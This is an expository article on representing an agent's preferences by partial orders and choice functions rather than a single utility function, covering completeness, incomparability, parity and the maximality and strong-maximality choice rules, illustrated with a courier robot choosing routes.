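# Representing an agent's preferences by choice functions and partial orders instead of a single utility function

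## Preference orderings and what a single utility function assumes

In decision theory and economics, an agent prefers one option to another when it ranks the first above the second. A utility function represents these rankings by assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked options, so the agent chooses well by picking the option with the highest number. Textbook models of rational choice usually start from a utility function, and so do many designs for artificial agents. But some patterns of preference do not fit any single utility function. Partial orders, which can leave some pairs of options unranked, and choice functions, which record what an agent may pick from each set of options, can describe agents with such preferences.

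Utility once meant pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists before the twentieth century largely agreed that people seek pleasure and that its quantity determines their preferences. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should keep to judgements of more and less. After Pareto, utility became a numerical summary of preferences rather than their explanation. An option has a higher utility because the agent prefers it, so whether an agent has a utility function depends on its preferences.

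### A courier with four routes

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across a town, and its designer scores each route from 0 to 10 for speed and for safety.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| A-minus | 8 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

The designer has no fixed rate for trading speed against safety, and so gives the robot a rule that counts one route as at least as good as another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both. A scores higher than A-minus on both, so the rule ranks A above A-minus. In each of the other five pairs, one route is faster and the other is safer, so the rule doesn't rank them.

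An option is anything the agent could choose, whether an outcome, an act, a plan or a policy; here the options are routes. The menu is the set of options available when the agent chooses. On a day when roadworks close B, the menu is A, A-minus and C. Weak preference, written x ≽ y, means that the agent considers x at least as good as y, and the other relations are defined from it. The agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, as with A and A-minus. It is indifferent between x and y when both hold, as it would be between A and a parallel street that also scored 9 and 3. When neither holds, as with A and B, the two options are incomparable.

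*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) likens preferences to the answers to a questionnaire with a question about every pair of alternatives. The answers rank the alternatives but don't show how strongly the agent prefers one to another. The questionnaire would have six questions for four routes and 499,500 for a thousand. The courier's rule determines the answer to one of the six.

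The conditions and types of ordering that matter most are these:

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x | Ranking the routes by speed alone: A, A-minus, C, B |
| Transitivity | If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z | A parcel at noon is at least as good as one at one, one at one as good as one at two, and so noon as good as two |
| Acyclicity | No series x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ ≻ x₁ | A collector who prefers each of three stamps to the next, in a circle, violates it |
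| Quasi-ordering (preorder) | Transitive, and x ≽ x for every x | The four routes together with the parallel street |
| Partial order | A quasi-ordering without indifference between distinct options | The four routes alone |

Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Indifference is therefore not transitive here, although strict preference has no cycles.

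### When a utility function exists

A utility function u represents a preference relation if, for all options x and y, x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Any relation represented this way must be complete: given any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. It must also be transitive, because ≥ is transitive. If an agent has even one pair of options for which neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds, no utility function represents its preferences in this sense.

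On a finite set, the two conditions are also enough for a utility function to exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states in its first theorem. One way to build the function is to set each option's utility to the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is no smaller. If x ≽ y fails, then by completeness y ≻ x. By transitivity, y's count then includes every option that x's count includes. It also includes y itself, which x's count does not, so y's count is larger. If a robot ranks B above C, C above A, and A above A-minus, these options get the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

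The result extends to countable sets, whose members can be listed even if the list never ends. In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean goes down the list and assigns each new option a number that ranks it correctly against the finitely many options already numbered. A suitable number always exists because there is another number between any two.

On larger sets of options, a complete and transitive ranking can lack a utility function. Suppose a courier ranks routes by safety, which can take any real value, and uses speed only to decide between equally safe routes. This ranking, called lexicographic, is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. Dean's proof considers two options at each level of the first criterion, which in this case are a slow route and a fast one at each level of safety. A utility function would have to give the fast route a higher number than the slow one,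 so each safety level would take up an interval of the number line. These intervals could not overlap, because any safer route outranks both. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu gave a condition that rules such cases out. Preferences are continuous if, whenever every option in a convergent sequence is at least as good as x, the limit is also at least as good as x, and likewise for "at most as good". When options are bundles of measurable quantities, a complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function. The lexicographic courier's preferences are not continuous. The courier prefers every route with speed 1 and safety just above 5 to a route with speed 2 and safety 5. But as safety falls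 towards 5, the speed-1 routes approach one with speed 1 and safety 5, which the courier ranks below the speed-2 route. Continuity is sufficient for a utility function to exist but not necessary. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler 2020) cites the necessary and sufficient condition, a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in the set satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y.

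This last complication matters less for a robot, because software stores scores to finite precision and can distinguish only finitely many options. So the conditions that restrict its preferences in practice are completeness and transitivity.

### Adding probabilities

So far, the numbers represent only the order of the agent's preferences. Any transformation that keeps this order gives an equally good utility function, so averages of the numbers are meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of utility 2 or 4 has an average utility of 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order of the four prizes but lifts the second average to 5, above the first.

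An agent that acts under uncertainty needs utilities that can be meaningfully averaged. *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route past some stairs or a long route with less chance of an accident, and can wear protective pads or not. There are eight outcomes, from severe damage to a quick trip without the weight of the pads. The robot chooses among lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes.

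In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, identified the preferences over lotteries that amount to maximising expected utility. They needed four axioms:

1. Completeness, now over all lotteries.
2. Transitivity, likewise.
3. Continuity: if x ≽ y ≽ z, there is a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between y and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise.
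4. Independence: for any z and any p above 0, x ≽ y exactly when the agent weakly prefers "x with probability p, otherwise z" to "y with probability p, otherwise z".

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, EU(L) = Σ pₖ u(oₖ), for some function u on outcomes, where pₖ is the probability of outcome oₖ in lottery L. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, so au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b.

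Poole and Mackworth derive utilities from an agent's preferences between gambles. The utility u(o) of an outcome o is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between o and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Replacing every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome is then Σ pₖ u(oₖ), the expected utility. For example, if a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 0.75 chance of Cardiff and a 0.25 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

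Completeness is a stronger assumption here than it was for a plain list of routes, because every outcome needs one exact probability at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble on the best one. Suppose a robot ranks a slow, safe trip below a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome and above one with a 10 per cent chance, but has no ranking between the trip and some of the gambles in between. The construction may then fail to assign the trip a number.

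Independence has well-known critics, including the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 devised pairs of lotteries over which many people violate it without seeming irrational. Completeness and transitivity are assumed even in theories that don't take probabilities as given. For example, the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, and its first axiom is that the preference ranking is complete and transitive.

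### Does having to act mean having a ranking?

Textbooks on artificial agents tend to justify completeness briefly. Poole and Mackworth write, "Agents have to act, so they must have preferences." *Axioms of rationality*, a section of a textbook on robot planning, explains the same axiom as "You must be able to make up your mind."

The strength of this argument depends on what a preference is. On the revealed preference view, popular among economists, preferences are dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness then holds automatically, provided the agent must choose something. By its account, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. An agent can lack such a judgement about two options and still choose between them. The courier at the depot will drive off along some route, but taking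 A does not show that it ranks A at least as high as B, because it may have tossed a coin. An agent that must act needs a rule that returns something from every menu, which is a weaker requirement than a complete ranking.

A defender of utility functions can take a more careful position. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that an agent may leave gaps if it could fill them without violating the other requirements of rationality. The courier robot's preferences meet this requirement because any fixed pair of positive weights on speed and safety yields a complete ranking that keeps A above A-minus. But different weights fill the gaps differently, and the designer has given the robot no reason to use one pair over another.

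### Why no single number fits the courier

A single utility function cannot represent A and B as incomparable, because any two real numbers satisfy u(A) ≥ u(B) or u(B) ≥ u(A). Letting equal utilities mean "unranked" does not solve the problem. A and A-minus are both unranked against B, so u(A) = u(B) = u(A-minus), which gives A and A-minus the same utility although A is strictly better.

Intervals can represent some preferences that single numbers cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a representation in which each option receives a range of numbers, and x ≻ y holds only when all of x's range lies above all of y's. This captures the strict preferences among the four routes if A gets the range 3 to 4, A-minus gets 1 to 2, and B and C each get 1 to 4. But it fails if we add a route B-minus with speed 2 and safety 8, which B beats on both scores. A's range must lie above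 A-minus's, and B's above B-minus's. If the lower end of A's range is at least as high as the lower end of B's, A's range also lies wholly above B-minus's, so A ranks above B-minus. If B's lower end is higher, B ranks above A-minus. Both pairs are trade-offs, so either way the representation adds a preference that the designer did not specify.

A single function can preserve the preferences that exist. Adding the two scores gives A and B 12 each, and A-minus and C 10 each, so A still ranks above A-minus. But the sum also makes A as good as B and better than C, and the designer endorsed neither comparison. So x ≻ y guarantees u(x) > u(y), but the converse can fail.

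*Preferences and Utility*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, advises readers who reject the consequences of the axioms to ask which axiom to give up. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann gave up completeness and built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later showed, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, how a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences in place of a single function.

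### The difficulties for an autonomous agent

AI researchers took up the question in the 1990s, under the name of qualitative decision theory. They were trying to automate decisions and found that the machine often lacked the utilities it was supposed to maximise. A spacecraft or household robot encounters situations that its designers did not foresee and for which nobody has specified its preferences. A program that advises people starts with no information about what its client wants. The client offers generalities, such as a wish to retire early, and may drop them after a few questions. Even an agent that can work out the missing comparisons may not have time to do so.

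Four difficulties recur in such cases. Options can be incomparable, as A and B are. Transitivity can fail. A courier that compares each pair of routes on whichever feature stands out for that pair may prefer the first of three routes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The menu can be open-ended, so that a planner that generates routes as it goes must set off before it has seen them all, although an endless list does not by itself rule out a utility function, as the countable case shows. Finally, the courier may have to choose partway through a trip, when the turns it has already taken determine which routes are left.

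## Incomparability, and how it differs from indifference and from ignorance

A courier robot that prefers neither of two routes might be indifferent between them, might have no ranking of them, or might have a ranking that nobody has yet worked out. If these are the only routes available, its behaviour can look the same in all three cases. The differences appear when one route improves slightly or the robot can ask for more information.

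### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is the usual way to show that two options are not equally good. Applied to the courier's routes, it has three premises:

1. The courier prefers neither A-minus nor B to the other.
2. It prefers A to A-minus.
3. It does not prefer A to B.

Suppose the courier were indifferent between A-minus and B. A is at least as good as A-minus, which would be at least as good as B, so by transitivity A would be at least as good as B. By premise 3 the courier does not strictly prefer A to B, so B would also have to be at least as good as A. Since A-minus would be at least as good as B, it would then be at least as good as A, which contradicts premise 2. So A-minus and B are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

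The premises about the courier are true because its designer wrote the rule that way, but philosophers apply the argument to cases where nobody has stipulated the answer. Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce presented an older version, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

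Because the argument needs transitivity, it can mislead when an agent cannot tell similar options apart. For example, a coffee drinker who notices only differences of ten or more grains of sugar has no preference between 12 grains and 6, or between 6 and none, but she may prefer none to 12. All three premises then hold, yet it would be odd to call the cups incomparable, since they differ on a single scale and she just fails to notice small differences. A designer whose robot measures speed with a noisy sensor should rule out this explanation before concluding that the robot's options are incomparable.

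### Four readings of the result

Raz concludes that no ranking exists, and he argues for this partly from relationships. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He does not say that companionship is worth more, because that would imply that people who took the money were acting against reason. In his view, there are reasons for each of two incomparable options, so either choice is justified. A designer who agrees with Raz should leave A and B unranked and give the robot a separate rule for picking one.

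Ruth Chang thinks the two careers are comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she rejects the assumption that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, and adds a fourth relation, being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

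*Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) objects that "comparable with" is a vague predicate and that the argument exploits this vagueness. If so, the argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The courier's rule also violates Chang's principle. A route with speed 3 and safety 3 is worse than B, which is just as fast and safer. If that route's speed rises to 4, the rule no longer ranks the two. Chang could answer that the rule is too crude to capture how good the routes are, but the rule is consistent, so not all preference orderings obey her principle.

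The difference between parity and incomparability affects how an agent can justify its choices. Chang holds that a choice is objectively rational only if some positive comparison supports it, which parity provides and incomparability does not. She adds that when two options are on a par, a person can create a reason to stick with one by committing to it. A designer could imitate this by having the robot record that it took A over B and repeat the choice whenever the same pair comes up.

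John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. On his view, one of the three standard relations likewise holds between the two careers, but it is indeterminate which. Suppose the right weights are w on speed and 1 − w on safety, and nothing determines w more exactly than that it lies between 0 and 1. A then scores 3 + 6w, A-minus 2 + 6w and B 9 − 6w. The first premise, that neither A-minus nor B is better, requires w to be exactly 7/12. The third, that A is not better than B, requires w to be at most 1/2. So at least one premise is false whatever the weight. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) argues similarly that people accept the premises because they hear "not better" as "not definitely better".

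Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on the principle that if y is not more F than x, and it is not determinately false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y. Dorr and colleagues share his conclusion but reject the principle. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a statue. At some point during the soldering, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze, without the crown, is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier. Broome's principle would then imply that the statue is heavier, when this should be indeterminate.

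If the ranking is merely vague, a designer has less reason to avoid a single utility function. Setting w to 0.6 is arbitrary, but so is any exact boundary for baldness. The robot should, however, use the same weight throughout. Preferring A-minus to B requires a weight above 7/12, and preferring B to A requires one below 1/2, so no single weight supports both.

Finally, there may be a definite ranking that is too hard to discover. The designer then faces ordinary uncertainty, and the robot can gather evidence or average over the possibilities. If all values of w are equally likely and a point is worth the same under every weight, the expected scores are 6 for A, 6 for B and 5 for A-minus. The robot then prefers B to A-minus, whereas a robot with no ranking of the two has no such preference. By averaging, a robot that is uncertain about the correct complete ranking can still get a complete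 ranking to act on.

### Missing preferences and missing answers

For software that acts for a client, it matters why the client's ranking has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that the client can resolve in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. A gap with one resolution usually comes from a lack of knowledge or reflection, and the client could find the answer by thinking harder. A gap with no resolution can arise when the client has no common basis for comparing the options, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

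Suppose a client has a fixed weight w but has not revealed it. The software can rank A above A-minus, but the other five pairs are open. The client then says she prefers B to A, so w is below 1/2. It follows that B is also better than A-minus and C, and that C is better than A-minus. Her answer settles four of the five open pairs, leaving only the comparison between A and C.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that work this way. The software keeps every model of the client's preferences that fits her statements so far, and treats x as "necessarily preferred" to y when all these models rank x at least as high as y. The resulting relation is incomplete and can look just like the courier's rule, but more pairs become comparable as the client answers more questions.

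A missing comparison between A and B can mean that the client has no ranking of them or that nobody has asked her for one. If software treats an unasked question as incomparability, it may choose A for a client who firmly prefers B. If she really has no ranking and the software keeps requiring one, it will record a preference she does not have.

### Reasons to doubt completeness

Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought all the axioms describe people inaccurately, but that completeness is also hard to accept as a requirement of rationality. Some comparisons concern hypothetical situations the person will never face, and others are too complex for intuition. Some people will also make only rough statements of preference. For example, someone might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance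 of tea, reverse the preference when the chances are swapped, and decline to name an exact break-even point.

These reasons are not equally strong. A better reasoner might be able to solve a problem that is too complex for intuition, so complexity is consistent with either an unknown ranking or a missing one. The cocoa drinker is a better example of a missing ranking, because she may have thought the matter through and still have no break-even point. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give a medical case in which one treatment should add 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality and another 15 years at 90 per cent. These come to 14 and 13.5 quality-adjusted years, but a patient may see no reason to choose on that basis. Karni and Vierø also quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can state neither a preference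 nor indifference.

Cailloux and Destercke add evidence from psychology. People who face the same pair of options repeatedly often change their choice. This could be random noise around a complete ranking, but some reversals are systematic. In one study by Amos Tversky and colleagues, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead supplied a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up.

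Whether such reversals show incompleteness depends on how preference is defined. Cailloux and Destercke require an attraction that persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in context, and many pairs of options produce no such attraction. Someone could instead credit people with two complete rankings, one for choosing and one for matching. Cailloux and Destercke accept that narrowing the definition can preserve completeness in an experiment, but they doubt that it suits a recommender system, whose users may not want advice that depends on how the system asked the question.

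### The case for universal comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that any two things that can be assessed for goodness are comparable in goodness, and that the same holds for every other comparative. Their evidence is how people reason with comparatives. People who hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's infer that Kyle's is better. This inference would be invalid if the papers could be incomparable, but it seems as secure as the transitivity of "better".

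They also argue from a chain of clarinet careers, each paying $10 less than the one before. If some law career is supposedly incomparable with both careers in one neighbouring pair, there should be such a law career for every neighbouring pair. At some point the clarinet careers stop being good, so one pair consists of the last good career and the next one down, which isn't good. If the law career for that pair is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it isn't good, it is worse than the higher-paid one. So it is comparable with one of them after all.

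This argument assumes that anything good is better than anything that isn't good, a principle that Dorr and colleagues call Strong Monotonicity. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) defends the possibility of incomparable values against the arguments that start from this principle.

Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the small-improvement argument would rule out reasonable judgments of equality. A hiring committee can reasonably say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that, if the CVs were equally good, one more class taught by either candidate would have broken the tie.

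Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, a designer can still build an agent with an incomplete ranking. They exclude from their thesis expressions such as "at least as edifying and entertaining as", which they take to mean "at least as edifying and at least as entertaining". The courier's rule, "at least as fast and safe as", has the same form. Their thesis is a problem only for a designer who claims that when the rule leaves two routes unranked, neither is at least as good as the other, or that a client likes neither at least as much as the other.

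### What forced choices reveal

The textbook argument that agents have to act can also be made in terms of behaviour. An observer could offer the robot every pair of routes and record that it prefers whichever one it takes, which would leave no pair unranked.

The trouble is that this record may not be transitive. Suppose the courier tosses a coin whenever its rule does not rank two routes. It might take A-minus over B on Monday, B over A on Tuesday and A over A-minus on Wednesday. The recorded preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent, although the courier's rule contains no cycle. (Whether someone could exploit such choices with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off, is a separate question.)

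*Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler 2005) contrasts such revealed preferences with psychological preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) notes that it is natural to think of psychological preferences as incomplete. The courier's rule is transitive but incomplete, and the record of its choices is complete but not transitive, so no utility function represents either.

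A defender of completeness might reply that a robot that tosses a coin is simply indifferent. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, show that observed choices can sometimes tell the two apart. Karni and Vierø use an equivalent definition, on which an agent is indifferent between two options only if everything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. For A-minus and B, the route that makes the difference is A:

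| Menu | Possible choices if A-minus and B are equally good | Possible choices if they are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| A-minus and B | Either | Either |
| A and A-minus | A | A |
| A and B | A | Either |

If the robot sometimes takes B when A is available, it is not indifferent between A-minus and B. Its choices also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition. Under this axiom, if an agent may choose x when y is available, then whenever both are available and it may choose y, it may also choose x. The robot may take A-minus when the only alternative is B, but when all three routes are open, it may take B and never takes A-minus. Eliaz and Ok base their theory on a weaker axiom.

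The test requires an observer to know every option the agent might choose from a menu, and seeing one choice per menu is not enough to learn this. Training data that makes people always pick the better of two answers can lose the same information. The test also shares a weakness with the small-improvement argument, because the coffee drinker who cannot taste small differences would produce the same pattern as an agent with incomparable options.

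Experimenters can learn more by letting people defer a choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that people chose more consistently when they could defer than when they had to pick something. Some people's deferrals did not fit the standard model, and for most of them, incomplete but transitive preferences explained the behaviour better.

Karni and Vierø describe an experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between a bet and lotteries with the same prizes but various known chances of winning. In each choice, people could also take a fifty-fifty mixture of the bet and the lottery. Someone who is indifferent at one chance of winning should prefer the lottery at any higher chance, so indifference can explain taking the mixture only one time. Someone who likes mixtures might take it repeatedly, but should also be willing to pay a little to keep it. About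 half the participants took the mixture several times and, in some instances, refused to pay to keep it.

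## Choosing from a partial order: best, maximal and strongly maximal options

An incomplete ranking can still guide choice, because an agent can rule out any option it ranks below another on the menu. The courier does not rank A against B, but it ranks A above A-minus, so it should never choose A-minus when A is available. How many options remain depends on the criterion an option must meet to be chosen.

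### Taking the best, or taking what nothing beats

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen distinguished optimising from maximising. An optimising agent chooses an optimal option, which is an x in the menu S that is at least as good as every other option (x ≽ y for every y in S). A maximising agent chooses a maximal option, which is an x in S such that no other option is strictly better than it (no y in S satisfies y ≻ x).

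Every optimal option is maximal, since x ≽ y rules out y ≻ x. The converse requires completeness, which ensures that x is at least as good as y whenever y is not strictly preferred to x. An agent with a complete ranking therefore makes the same choices under either test.

Sen illustrates the difference between optimal and maximal options with Buridan's ass, the legendary donkey that starves between two haystacks. Its options are the left haystack, the right haystack and starving. If the ass considered the haystacks equally good, both would be optimal and it could take either. Suppose instead that it cannot rank them, perhaps because one is larger and the other fresher. Then neither haystack is at least as good as the other, so no option is optimal, and an ass that accepts only an optimal option will starve. Both haystacks are still maximal, because the ass prefers each of them to starving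 and neither to the other.

The courier also has no optimal route, because an optimal route would need to score at least 9 for both speed and safety, and none does. A, B and C are maximal, while A-minus is not, because A beats it. If roadworks close B, A and C are still maximal. If only A and A-minus are open, A is optimal and is the only maximal route.

Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, prove that a finite menu always contains a maximal option if the agent's strict preferences have no cycles. The agent can find one by starting with any option and, whenever another beats it, moving to that one. Without cycles, the agent never returns to an option it has left, so on a finite menu it eventually reaches one that nothing beats.

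### Whether to give up transitivity as well

The courier's ranking has gaps but is transitive. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Richard Bradley argues that full transitivity is too strong a requirement when preferences can be incomplete. If an agent has x ≽ y and y ≽ z, transitivity requires it to rank x against z even when it has no basis for doing so. Bradley would require only that the agent not strictly prefer z to x.

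His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as intervals:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their intervals overlap. Otherwise, the student with the higher interval is better. Ann ranks above Bob because she is better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally because Carol is better at maths and Bob is better at English. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked.

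Since Ann ranks above Bob and Bob ranks equal to Carol, the teacher would have to rank Ann above Carol by transitivity. Bradley accepts that she may draw this conclusion but denies that rationality requires her to.

One could object that the teacher's method ignores a reason to favour Ann, whose intervals are five marks higher than Carol's at both ends in both subjects. It is also odd to call students equal when each is better at one subject, and unranked when they are level in both. The courier's rule would leave Bob and Carol unranked because each is better at one subject. But if the teacher swapped her "equal" and "unranked" verdicts, her ranking would still violate transitivity, because Carol would be Ann's equal and Ann would rank above Bob, yet Carol would not rank above Bob. The choice of student, however, does depend on how she assigns these verdicts.

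### Strong maximality

Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. None of the three students is optimal, because Ann and Carol are unranked relative to each other and Bob ranks below Ann. Ann and Carol are both maximal, because nobody ranks above either of them.

Bradley thinks this result is wrong. It allows Carol to win but not Bob, although the teacher considers them equally good. He proposes two conditions for choices based on preferences. An agent should never choose an option when it strictly prefers another on the menu, and if two options on the menu are equally good, it should be allowed to choose both or neither. Maximality satisfies the first condition but can violate the second. His alternative, strong maximality, works by elimination:

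1. Eliminate every option that something on the menu beats.
2. Among the options that are left, eliminate any that is exactly as good as an eliminated one.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to eliminate.

In the teacher's case, step 1 eliminates Bob and step 2 eliminates Carol, who is his equal. Repeating step 2 changes nothing because Ann is not Carol's equal, so only Ann remains. If Bob had not been a candidate, both Ann and Carol would have survived. Carol's elimination therefore depends on Bob being a candidate, even though he cannot win, which is relevant to whether choices are consistent across menus.

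Bradley considers the objection that his rule indirectly reintroduces the transitivity of indifference. He answers that the agent can apply the procedure one comparison at a time, using only the preferences it already has. That is true, and the teacher never acquires a preference for Ann over Carol. But when all three candidates are present, she makes the same choice as a teacher who had ranked Ann first.

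Strong maximality also requires the agent to know which pairs are equal and which are incomparable. If the teacher swaps her two verdicts, Ann and Carol become equal and Bob and Carol become unranked. Step 1 still eliminates Bob, but no one is now equal to him, so Ann and Carol both survive. Maximality selects Ann and Carol in both versions because it uses only strict preferences, so it is the safer rule for a robot whose designer cannot reliably tell indifference from incomparability.

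When preferences are transitive, the two rules select the same options. If y beats an option that is exactly as good as x, then y also beats x, so step 1 has already eliminated x. The courier is left with A, B and C under either rule.

### When each rule gives a choice

Bradley proves what an agent's preferences must be like for each rule to leave at least one option on every menu, assuming a finite set of options:

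| Rule | An agent may choose x if | Always leaves an option exactly when preferences are |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | x is at least as good as everything on the menu | Complete and acyclic |
| Maximality | Nothing on the menu beats x | Acyclic |
| Strong maximality | x survives the elimination procedure | Suzumura consistent |

Suzumura consistency, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976, means that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. It is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity, which excludes only cycles made up entirely of strict preferences.

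An optimal option is guaranteed to exist only if preferences are complete, since a menu of two incomparable options has none. If the options on a menu form a cycle of strict preferences, each is worse than another option on the menu, so none is maximal.

Strong maximality can eliminate every option on a menu. Suppose the options form a cycle of weak preferences, at least one of which is strict. Step 1 eliminates the worse option in a strict preference. The next option in the cycle is either worse than the eliminated one, so step 1 removes it too, or exactly as good, so step 2 does. The same reasoning applies to each remaining option in turn. This cannot happen if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. We can then treat each group of options linked by indifference as a single option, and say that one group beats another if some member of the first is strictly preferred to some member of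 the second. The groups cannot beat one another in a cycle, so at least one group is unbeaten.

Strong maximality can fail by eliminating every option, as it does for the coffee drinker who notices only differences of ten or more grains of sugar. Suppose she prefers less sugar, is indifferent between cups she cannot tell apart, and has a thousand cups containing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999 grains. The maximal options are the ten cups with 0 to 9 grains, which is a sensible answer. Under strong maximality, step 1 eliminates every cup with 10 or more grains. Step 2 then eliminates the cups with 1 to 9 grains, because she cannot distinguish them from the cup with 10. Repeating step 2 eliminates the last cup, the unsweetened one, because she cannot distinguish it from the cup with 1.

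*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) shows that complete preferences with this kind of intransitive indifference always violate Suzumura consistency. The teacher avoids the problem only because she leaves Ann and Carol unranked. If she called them equal and kept her other judgments, strong maximality would eliminate all three students. A robot with a noisy sensor should therefore not record "too close to tell" as indifference if it chooses by strong maximality.

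### Completing a ranking

Suzumura consistency also determines whether an agent could fill the gaps in its ranking. A completion, which economists call an ordering extension, is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all the agent's weak and strict preferences. Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 work implies that every quasi-ordering has a completion. Suzumura showed that a relation has one if and only if it is Suzumura consistent.

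Bossert and Suzumura prove that a preference relation has a completion exactly when it is consistent, meaning that if the agent strictly prefers x to y, no chain of weak preferences leads from y back to x. If there were such a chain, any transitive ranking that kept it would make y at least as good as x, which contradicts the strict preference. So an inconsistent relation has no completion. If the relation is consistent, adding every comparison that transitivity implies cannot overturn a strict preference, because that would require such a chain. The result is a quasi-ordering, which can be extended to a complete ordering by Szpilrajn's theorem.

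The courier's ranking has many completions, including ranking by speed alone and ranking by the sum of the two scores. The teacher's has only one, with Ann first and Bob and Carol tied below her, which helps explain why strong maximality excludes Carol. If preferences are Suzumura consistent, the strongly maximal options on a finite menu are exactly those that come top in at least one completion of the preferences over that menu. A completion must place x below y whenever a chain of weak preferences from y to x includes a strict one, and the procedure eliminates x in just these cases.

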